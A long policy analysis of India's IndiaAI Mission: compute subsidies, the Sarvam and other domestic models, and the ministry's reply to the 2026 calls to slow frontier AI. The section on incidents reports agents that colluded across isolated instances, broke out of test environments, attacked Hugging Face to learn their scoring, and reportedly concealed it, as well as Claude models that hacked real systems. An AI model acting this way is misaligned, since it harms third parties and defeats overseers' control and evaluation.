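The ministers did not explain the figure in either reply. They may have left out the model developers' allocations, or counted only some kinds of request. The subsidy total gives a rough alternative estimate. At ₹140 an hour, ₹1,326 crore would pay for about 95 million H100-hours if the government covered the whole bill, and about 237 million if it covered 40 per cent. These estimates are ten to twenty-five times the figure given to Parliament.

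| Computing power | Operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average Mission project | 6 × 10^22 | July total divided by 237 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | Model size and training text |
| EU threshold for one model | 1 × 10^25 | AI Act |
| All Mission projects, July figure | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.3 million H100-hours |
| All first-round H100s for 100 days | 4.5 × 10^25 | 12,896 chips in one cluster |
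| All Mission projects, from the subsidy | 1.4 to 3.4 × 10^26 | 95 to 237 million H100-hours |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Estimate by the research group Epoch AI |

On the most generous reading, all the computing India had allotted to its projects came to about two-thirds of what xAI, an American company, probably used for one model, Grok 4, in 2025. Frontier developers do not publish such figures for their 2026 models, which probably took more. India could not have pooled its chips for such a run, because a large training run needs thousands of chips on one very fast network and the providers keep theirs in separate data centres. Even in a single building, all 12,896 H100s from the first round would take about three years to match the estimate for Grok 4.

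### The twenty model proposals

By the end of April 2025 the Mission had received 506 proposals for domestic models, according to a release on the website of the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (2025). By July 2026 it had chosen 20, which Vaishnaw described as 12 large language models and 8 small ones. In August Prasada called the 12 large models "Large Multimodal Models", meaning models that handle images or sound as well as text, and said that the applicants would keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

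Developers had released five of the 20 models by July, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Business Standard reported that by November, Soket had also released EKA-1, and ZenteiQ had released two small models with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. An official expected other companies, including Fractal and Tech Mahindra, to take another 12 to 15 months.

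Takshashila found that over 85 per cent of the compute subsidy had gone to teams developing domestic generative models, which is odd for a programme that officials describe as focused on applications. Takshashila regards these models as a way for citizens to reach public services by speaking or typing in their own language, and on this view a speech model for Bhojpuri speakers is part of an application. That argument is convincing for speech and translation, but less so for a general-purpose language model that also has to write software, because Indian developers can already choose from strong open models made elsewhere.

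#### Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models

Sarvam's two language models, launched at the New Delhi summit, are the Mission's most substantial result so far. The government had selected Sarvam to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters for public services, and the larger of the two models is slightly smaller than that.

Both are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Running one therefore takes much less computation than its full size would suggest. Sarvam says the larger model uses about 10 billion of its 105 billion parameters at a time. The company trained it from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, code, mathematics and multilingual material, and gave extra weight to ten widely spoken Indian languages.

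Engineers estimate training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam's larger model, this comes to about 7 × 10^23 operations, excluding later training in following instructions and reasoning. DeepSeek V3 took between four and five times as much in 2024, and Grok 4 probably took about 700 times as much. By 2025, Chinese companies had also published open models with a trillion parameters, roughly ten times the size of Sarvam's. Those models are free to download, so Sarvam has to compete on Indian languages, running costs or the assurance that no foreign government can cut off future versions.

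There is less evidence on the models' quality. The Indian models sometimes outperform leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. This is plausible, because frontier developers have had less reason to work on scanned forms in Odia or Kannada than in English. Reading such forms well is also useful to Indian government offices, which have many of them. But these results don't show how the models compare at programming or scientific reasoning.

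An official went further in November, telling Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. The official did not name the models or the test, and without the test the percentage means little. If a frontier model answers 95 of 100 exam questions and a domestic model answers 76, the domestic model has reached 80 per cent of the frontier model's score. But on week-long programming tasks, the frontier model might complete half and the domestic model almost none. CERT-In's experience in July better shows what such a gap means in practice, since the government had substitutes of roughly this quality and still badly wanted Mythos.

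#### BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Avataar

BharatGen plans a trillion-parameter model but has so far released smaller multilingual ones. Gnani.ai has built a speech-to-speech model, which processes sound directly. Most voice assistants instead turn speech into text, have a language model write a reply, and then read the reply aloud. Processing sound directly can shorten the delay and preserve tone of voice, which could matter a good deal for people who do not read easily.

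Avataar launched Varya, a video model with 14 billion parameters, in June 2026. Video models usually refine random noise into a picture over many steps, and Avataar says it has cut the number of steps from 50 to 4. Its chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, promised 211 seconds of video for ₹100 and said that generation was 27 times faster and cheaper, according to The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). Any customer can easily check the price, but the factor of 27 is harder to check because the article does not say which rival Aluru was comparing Varya with or whether the videos were equally good. At the launch Krishnan, the IT secretary, said that India "won't be second to anybody" in such work, which is hard to reconcile with the position his ministry took three months later.

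### Applications in use

The best evidence that India's strength is in applications would be services that many people use and that work better than what came before, but the government mostly publishes counts of projects. Officials had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries by late July, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). A week later, Prasada told Parliament that 11 hackathons and innovation challenges had produced 62 prototypes, and that public bodies had put 20 solutions into use.

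Twenty solutions is a modest number after more than two years, although it excludes anything companies and state governments built without the Mission's help. Prasada did not say how many people used them, and a pilot in one office would count the same as a service in every district hospital.

Bhashini, the government's translation and speech platform, has better figures. It opened in July 2022, and by early 2026 it supported more than 36 languages, had over 450 active customers and had passed 1.2 million downloads, according to PIB. That is fewer than one download for every thousand Indians. But downloads can overstate or understate use, because some people install an app and never open it again, while others unknowingly use Bhashini through government agency websites. The number of translations or calls a month and the error rates for each language would be more informative.

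For most of these services, no published evaluation compares users with similar people who don't use them. The Economic Survey's figure of 1.8 million farmers on one AI-based network does not show whether those farmers got better prices. A state could run such an evaluation without much difficulty by introducing a crop-advice service in half its districts first and comparing yields after two seasons. Without such evaluations, the ministry can show that it is trying to put applications first, but not how much good the applications do.

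The distribution of computing time gives more support to the ministry's case. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, government bodies ran 78, start-ups and small firms 46, and researchers 27, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). Government bodies thus had the most projects, although model developers receive most of the subsidy.

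### Why chips are idle while developers want more

Start-ups complain that they can't get the computing time they need, yet more than three-quarters of the chips in the scheme were idle when IndiaAI wrote to the providers. Akshita Singh's interviews suggest why. Kate estimated that training still accounts for about 80 per cent of the GPU-hours used, but that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups asking for chips want them for inference, to run chatbots and similar services for customers. A company with a live service needs computing time every day, at a predictable cost. Kate said that the scheme caps leases at seven days, which is awkward even for a team adapting an existing model, and that founders care more about predictable access than the lowest price.

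Model developers have a different complaint. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that much of the hardware suits inference better than frontier training, and that developers need commitments lasting several years. He also pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer. The five-year purchases in the latest bidding round may help with the commitments if the ministry passes the longer terms on to users. The ministry has also ordered its own system of around 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

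Experts disagree about who should get the best chips. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, would concentrate them on a few strong teams, because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately for large models. Subbarao would give researchers on multilingual language processing and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and then give more to start-ups that show results. Balaji's plan makes sense if the aim is to catch up with the frontier, but the government has said it is not trying to, so Subbarao's seems the better fit.

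The 38,231 chips in March and the 10,000 in the latest round come to less than half of the ministry's target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026. But with so many chips unused, the shortfall matters less than the lease terms and the mix of hardware.

### Data, talent and money

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), newspaper commentator Nishant Sahdev argues that the Mission has been subsidising the wrong thing. He would judge any subsidy by whether the thing it funds would happen without public money. He thinks computing clearly would, since chips and software improve every year and large companies compete to sell them. Nobody abroad is likely to collect good text and speech in India's smaller languages, so he would spend the money on that.

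His argument is strong for applications, which can use whatever chips are cheap at the time. It is weaker for large models, because frontier developers use more computing power each year, and the total cost of a competitive training run has risen even as each operation has become cheaper. A team that waits for prices to fall will pay less but end up with an outdated model. Subbarao agrees with Sahdev on the main point, however, and told Akshita Singh that even 50,000 H100s would not make up for a small collection of text in Indian languages.

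Money for datasets would not solve the problem alone. In the Carnegie India essays, Singh and colleagues describe a dataset as the end of a long process in which people speak a language, write it down and digitise it. Some Indian languages have several scripts and others have none. Developers often fall back on laws and government documents, but research in Africa found that native speakers found language digitised from such sources alien. A crop-advice service trained this way might be fluent but still confuse the farmers who call it. Avoiding that means paying communities to record and check their own speech, which is slow and produces less impressive figures than the count of 38,231 GPUs.

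India has plenty of AI workers but few researchers who know how to build a frontier model. A reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025) cites an industry forecast that India's AI workforce would roughly double between 2022 and 2027, to more than 1.25 million. Most of these people apply existing tools. Subbarao sees a shortage in narrower fields, such as new model architectures, training data selection and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), and does not think broad AI literacy programmes will fill it. Free Press Journal's *85% Of AI Developers Rely On Public Cloud* reports on a survey in which Indian developers also name talent and access to data among their main obstacles. About 96 per cent of them rely on open-source tools.

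Private money is scarce too. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI at about $1.2 billion in India in 2024, compared with $109 billion in the United States. Singh and colleagues put American capital spending on AI data centres at $400 billion in 2025. The Mission's budget for 2026-27 is ₹1,000 crore, a little over $100 million. Public funds for deep technology could narrow the gap slightly. The government has promised ₹1 lakh crore (a trillion rupees) over six years for research and development in fields including AI, biotechnology and energy. But it cut the first full year's allocation from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore, according to Takshashila.

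### Compute as leverage

Konark Bhandari, a fellow at Carnegie India, draws a different lesson from these gaps in an essay for Singh and colleagues' collection. He doubts that India can secure its position by trying to own a complete national supply of computing power. He thinks it should instead become good at a part of the supply chain that the leading AI powers depend on, and use that to bargain for access to the rest. He considers this urgent because India's negotiating terms may worsen as frontier AI grows.

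Bhandari's main candidate is the packaging and testing of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs in a data centre. Demand for CPUs rose in late 2025 as companies ran more AI services. Packaging is also technically easier than making advanced GPUs, and India has begun to build plants for it. Bhandari wants the government to collect detailed data on stocks and demand for chips, circuit boards, cooling systems and transformers, so that it knows where to build before shortages arrive. The government did the same for oil and gas when the conflict between the United States and Iran disrupted supplies. He also suggests that India use its role assembling Apple's phones to win work on Apple's other chips.

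The government had approved 12 semiconductor projects by August 2026, with a committed investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore, and three had begun commercial production. But an industry gives a country leverage only if customers would struggle to find another supplier. Malaysia, Taiwan and China already package chips on a large scale, so a buyer who disliked India's terms could go elsewhere. The same qualities that make packaging a realistic goal for India make it a weak bargaining tool, at least until Indian plants hold a large share of the market or offer something others can't.

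Data centres are another possible source of leverage. Rhodium Group considers India central to America's strategy for exporting AI, because foreign companies are building so much capacity there. To attract them, though, the central government is offering a 20-year tax holiday, and the states are offering concessions on land and power. The companies can still choose another country until they have built the data centres and filled them with expensive chips. After that, they can't easily move them, and India's bargaining position should improve.

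## The calls to slow frontier AI, July to September 2026

### The July statement

A few companies, most of them American, set the pace of frontier AI regardless of what India builds. In July 2026, many of their employees asked for a way to slow it down. The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, co-founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, two months before he published his own plan.

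The signatories think society may at some point need more time, for instance to develop security measures. But a company or country that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. A joint slowdown would avoid this, but nobody yet knows how to organise one or check that everyone is keeping to it. The signatories therefore asked first for tools to do both, which would build on existing work to monitor new models.

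Some added their own comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao of Meta warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

Guest writers on the economics blog Noahpinion examined the statement's claims and summarised their findings in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI or how severe the risks would be. They still favoured preparing, partly because a public backlash could otherwise lead to crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The July request suits this uncertainty because a government can fund verification research without committing to a slowdown.

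### The incidents behind the alarm

Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had not asked them to attack the platform. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

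Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, takes a harsher view in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. He writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology", and that the agents broke out in order to cheat and then concealed what they had done. Both accounts describe agents pursuing a better test result, not trying to seize power. The incident is hard to dismiss because agents with such an ordinary goal still attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

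Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between 30 July and 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Because the company's engineers share the blame, these incidents are weaker evidence about the models than the Hugging Face break-in.

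People can still misuse a model that does exactly what they ask. Martin notes that Anthropic had just reported attempts by users in unnamed countries to get Claude's help with research that could contribute to biological weapons.

Days before Amodei published his plan, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. He said that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already" (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Nobody can check this estimate, and other experts would give very different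 ones, but it is unusual for a company's head of alignment research to say publicly that the industry might kill everyone.

### Amodei's plan, measure by measure

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though this was a personal forecast.

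When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, he had thought it made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study the behaviour that worries them. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he was still not proposing to halt training.

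The plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR much the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Without evaluators inside, a company could announce a slowdown and continue training in private. Anthropic committed to the measure immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies.

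White reports, however, that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that chooses its own evaluators can also choose which governments see its models, which matters to any country that would have to rely on someone else's tests.

The next measure is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, because competitors are not normally free to agree on how fast to improve their products.

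Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be hardest. He compared this limit with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

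### How much time the plan could gain

Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The slowdown this requires depends on how close those levels are. If models would reach them in T years at full speed, developers would have to slow progress to T/(T + G) of that speed to gain G years.

| Time left at full speed | Pace needed to gain one year | Pace needed to gain two years |
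|---|---|---|
| 6 months | One-third | One-fifth |
| 1 year | One-half | One-third |
| 2 years | Two-thirds | One-half |

If the critical level is near Amodei's forecast for the botnet, the top two rows apply, and companies would have to slow down by at least half. That is a lot to ask of companies in a race, though Amodei expected progress to "still seem fast".

In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed its next model's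 pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks.

Olle Häggström, a long-standing critic of the race, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically, that the dangerous stretch of self-improvement will take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, far short of a year. At the proposed legal length, six waits would total between 12 and 18 months, roughly what Amodei hoped for.

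Even that is probably too generous, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait. Häggström is right that the voluntary version gains very little time. Amodei called it an experiment and a small first step. The case for his plan depends on governments passing something much closer to the legal version.

Amodei and Häggström also disagree about whether slowing down is enough. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and is unnecessary as long as developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that developers could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because an extra year is worth much less if a year of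 alignment research would not solve the problem.

### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went furthest in support. He promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, and told staff that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Altman also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing because of safety concerns.

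In a post days before Amodei's essay, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had called for mandatory national safety requirements and compatible international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop". But Altman said progress would remain rapid, though "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety checks and monitoring have significant costs. On this view, the slowdown is a by-product of doing safety work properly, which is less than the agreed limits Amodei wanted.

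Elon Musk, who founded xAI and runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that highly capable AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) names only Anthropic and OpenAI, not SpaceXAI, as having committed to the evaluators. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that "the direction is correct" but that parts of the proposal needed another look.

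Some technology executives were less supportive of a slowdown. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supported independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits across countries faster, and said that a handful of organisations must not control the process. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although Meta's chief scientist for AI had signed the July statement. Any voluntary agreement would therefore have started without Meta, one of the largest developers.

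### Motive and self-regulation

Critics pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from its own plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his worries come second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. Trent adds that a slowdown at the frontier protects the companies already there.

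Amodei's rivals supported him, which is some evidence that the plan doesn't serve only Anthropic. Their support is weaker evidence against Trent's objection, because all the leading companies might benefit if newcomers found it harder to catch up. AI shares fell in the week of the first essay, which suggests investors took it seriously. Anthropic had gone public by the time of the second, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but the rise is consistent with Häggström's view that a 14-day wait is not much of a sacrifice. None of this shows that the plan is wrong, since a company can profit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, but that profit is a reason for somebody outside the company to write the rule.

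Karpf's stronger argument is about enforcement. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Karpf replies that banks accept this only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such backing, he argues, evaluators would work among people earning several times as much, and many would apply for jobs at the company. If the AI companies paid them competitive salaries, they would depend on the firms they were meant to check. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, and cites another critic's view that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes.

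This is a good objection to the voluntary scheme, but a weaker one to the full plan, in which governments would require evaluators at every frontier company. Amodei's proposed law includes these evaluators. It would also have to specify who pays them and give them the right to report to a regulator without the company's permission.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow development, which they say would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

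American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition, but lets each decide for itself, even if they all make the same decision. The plaintiffs therefore need to prove an agreement. They rely heavily on public statements, especially Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies on the same day. They also trace the coordination back to the July statement, which mentions competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down.

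Publicly agreeing with a competitor's essay is not obviously a deal, particularly when Altman, Musk and Hassabis each endorsed something different. But if the companies then agreed on limits to their rate of progress, as Amodei proposed, that would be much closer to what the plaintiffs describe. Amodei anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such talks "or at least" enabled them. Altman said OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption to start work on safety.

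The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). By that standard, the July request to the US government was legitimate. OpenAI's decision to pause training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, was legitimate too, going by Fortune's report of 26 September. The suit threatens private agreements between companies and, if anything, strengthens the case for putting limits into law.

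### Competition and China

Martin compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, each unwilling to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Assurance doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if Amodei and Altman mean what they say about the danger, each would prefer a joint slowdown to winning the race, and races only for fear that the other will. Reliable verification could then be enough for both to slow down, which is the best argument for starting with the evaluators.

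Some months earlier, *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) had questioned the common belief that coordination on AI is infeasible. Grace asked what the difficulty was, when four of the people apparently trapped in the race were themselves warning of a huge and imminent risk. Her question is fair to ask of a few chief executives who can telephone one another, but it is harder to extend to governments such as China's, whose foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering.

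On China, Amodei proposed starting with agreements that would require little sacrifice from either side. He argued that slowing self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is true only if both sides slow down, which he conceded would be difficult to verify. Satellites can photograph missiles, but a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to use a dialogue planned for September to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, though it accepted that nobody should expect a treaty.

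### What the calls asked of countries without frontier laboratories

None of these proposals asked a country without a frontier developer to slow or stop any work on AI. The July signatories addressed the US government, and the evaluators Amodei proposed would work inside frontier companies. His common standards and speed limits were for developers operating at a scale no Indian company approached.

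Governments without AI laboratories could still take part in the international measures. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would need support well beyond the United States and China, because people can download capable open models almost anywhere. Countries that joined a global standards body might have to test their domestic models or refuse foreign models that failed testing. The July signatories also wanted an international effort. One of them, Christian Ryan of Anthropic, wrote that as a foreign national he saw American support for it as "existential".

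These roles remained vague. Amodei had spoken at the New Delhi summit in February, but when he restated his plan in November, he named only China as a partner for the United States in international coordination. According to the same summary, "democratic governments and industry" should govern the pace of AI together. India's government could reasonably count itself among those governments, but nobody had yet told it what it would be expected to do.

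## The IT ministry's answer in September 2026 and whether its argument holds

### Vaishnaw's remarks of 17 September

Five days after Amodei published his plan, Ashwini Vaishnaw said in an interview that AI needed regulation, as every new technology does, because each brings risks as well as benefits. The main purpose of regulation, he said, is user safety. Satya (2026), in *ఏఐ దూకుడుకు బ్రేకులు?*, a Telugu-language report of the interview, adds that Vaishnaw wanted to protect users without getting in the way of the technology. Vaishnaw had been moving in this direction since June, when he told PTI that India might need a new legal framework for AI, according to The Pioneer.

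Vaishnaw considered safety a much harder problem in AI than in nuclear power, where "the imagination of how to be safe is much easier", according to a PTI report that Business Standard published four days later. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might hurt people and build a barrier against each, but nobody can yet write such a list for an AI agent. A similar worry led the employees who signed the July statement to ask for the option of slowing down. Vaishnaw concluded instead that the government should work with industry to find the right way to regulate.

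"User safety" also poorly describes what went wrong that summer, since Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems. Rules written for users would cover a farmer who gets bad advice from a chatbot, but perhaps not a company attacked by an agent that is working on somebody else's task. Vaishnaw may have meant the phrase more broadly, since India's rules on deepfakes already protect people who never used the software.

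### The briefing of 21 September

The following Monday, journalists asked sources in Vaishnaw's ministry whether India was considering a slower pace, given the alarm abroad. The sources said they were concerned about safety, but that the problem arises with frontier models. They saw no reason to pause "any of our research" because India was "not at the frontier end of it". When journalists asked about AI agents that exceed their instructions, the sources said that companies already had to report such incidents and that the ministry was tightening the rules.

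The sources also said that India's intention from the beginning was "not necessarily to build frontier models" but to build applications and models that work for its people. PTI's headline mentions only applications. The sources' wording is more accurate, because the IndiaAI Mission has spent most of its compute subsidy on models. "Not necessarily" is also cautious, and would let a later government try to build frontier models without contradicting this one.

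PTI's reporters added as context that the global calls were "largely" about frontier models, and that the Trump administration had opposed a halt because it could help China. The reporters had asked their sources about India, and in the answers PTI quoted, the sources took no position on whether American companies should slow down.

### What Business Standard added on 28 September

A week later, Business Standard set out and extended the ministry's position in a longer analysis. The newspaper described India as "not yet a leading player" in the frontier race, which makes it sound like a late starter, whereas the ministry's sources had said that India never particularly meant to enter. The newspaper also argued that a US pause on frontier development does not necessarily give India a reason to stop building applications, models and infrastructure.

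Business Standard then made a new claim, that slowing down could delay India's efforts to build capabilities "that are still emerging". The ministry had argued that a pause was irrelevant to India, and in the answers PTI reported, nobody there said it would harm India's efforts.

The analysis also cites Sandip Patel, a technology executive, who argued at an awards event that India should focus on AI that is affordable, useful and secure. That argument supports the applications-first policy, but it is irrelevant to whether other countries should slow frontier AI.

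### The argument in four steps

The first three steps below come from the ministry's sources and the fourth from Business Standard.

1. The calls to slow down concern frontier models.
2. India does not build frontier models.
3. The calls therefore give India no reason to pause its own research.
4. Slowing down would also delay capabilities that India has yet to build.

The first step is correct, and would stop being correct only if governments adopted a much broader pause than the companies had proposed.

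The second step was also clearly correct in September 2026. Sarvam's larger model took roughly one seven-hundredth of the computing power that xAI probably used for Grok 4 a year earlier. But in November an official told Business Standard that some domestic models had reached up to 80 per cent of frontier capacity, to show that government departments could manage without foreign models. If domestic models were that close in general, Indian developers would soon have to consider whether the calls to slow frontier AI applied to them.

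The third step follows from the first two if one also assumes that research behind the frontier does not carry the dangers that prompted the calls. But "frontier" describes how a model ranks against others, while the danger depends on what the model can do. If the twenty best models in the world can all break into a poorly defended server, the twentieth is a threat to the server's owner even though nineteen others are better.

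By a rough calculation, the assumption might last about three to five years. If Indian developers start from Sarvam's model of February 2026 and increase their effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra chips, tenfold every year, they would close the 700-fold gap with Grok 4 in just under three years. At fourfold a year, they would need a little under five. By then Grok 4 will be far behind the frontier, but a model like it will still be able to do everything it could do in 2025. Indian developers will probably also reach whatever level of capability turns out to be dangerous, some years after the leaders, unless the leaders' experience persuades everyone to stop short of it.

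The ministry's conclusion is therefore sound for 2026, but it won't remain so indefinitely. No Indian model is known to have come close to the hacking ability of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and pausing work in Bengaluru would not have made anyone noticeably safer.

Business Standard's further claim is true almost by definition, since a developer who stops work finishes later. Delaying a speech model for Bhojpuri speakers by a year would be a real loss to them and would add almost nothing to safety, so a pause in India would be a bad idea even if the loss were small. But nobody had proposed a pause in India, and the newspaper's point does not count against a slowdown in California. Indian developers also have more pressing causes of delay, such as seven-day limits on chip leases and the shortage of text in Indian languages.

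### What the argument does not settle

The ministry's argument settles whether India should pause its own research, but not whether India should support a slowdown by others or whether the AI services Indians use are safe. Similarly, a country without nuclear reactors has none to shut down, but it can still ask its neighbours to run theirs safely, and it needs rules for the radioactive material its hospitals import. A reader could easily conclude from the briefing that India should not support a slowdown by others and that the AI services Indians use are safe, though the sources had said neither.

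The ministry's later conduct suggests that it considered frontier models a concern for India as well as for the countries that build them. In October Vaishnaw said that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). When the promised consultation paper was late, the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported in early December.

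### Reactions in India

Much of the Indian commentary appeared before the briefing or on the same day, and it deals with the companies' warnings rather than the ministry's reply. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who heads the cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubts that there will be a slowdown. He says the companies "need to walk the talk", but that competition will keep them going and that China might carry on if the United States stopped. He adds that improving a technology used to take skilled people, but a company can now do it by spending on infrastructure alone.

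If Desai is right that nobody else was going to pause, the ministry gave up nothing by declining to do so. But India's other problem would then be worse, because frontier models would keep reaching Indian banks, ministries and criminals as fast as before, and the government would have less time to prepare for each one.

In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) thought Amodei, Altman and Musk might be backing a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but warned that dismissing the danger on that account could be catastrophic. The ministry's sources avoided this mistake, since they never called the warnings exaggerated and said only that India was not building the models in question.

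The analysts CNA consulted were closest to the ministry's view, since they considered wider adoption and its consequences a more immediate concern for India than frontier risk. Ranking the problems by urgency is reasonable for a government with few officials who understand AI, but the more distant problem may need longer preparation. A government that wants its own people to be able to test a frontier model in 2028 has to start hiring and training them well before then.

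Other commentators wanted India to do more. Their arguments, and some that follow from the government's own statements, amount to three objections to the ministry's answer.

### Indian services depend on foreign models

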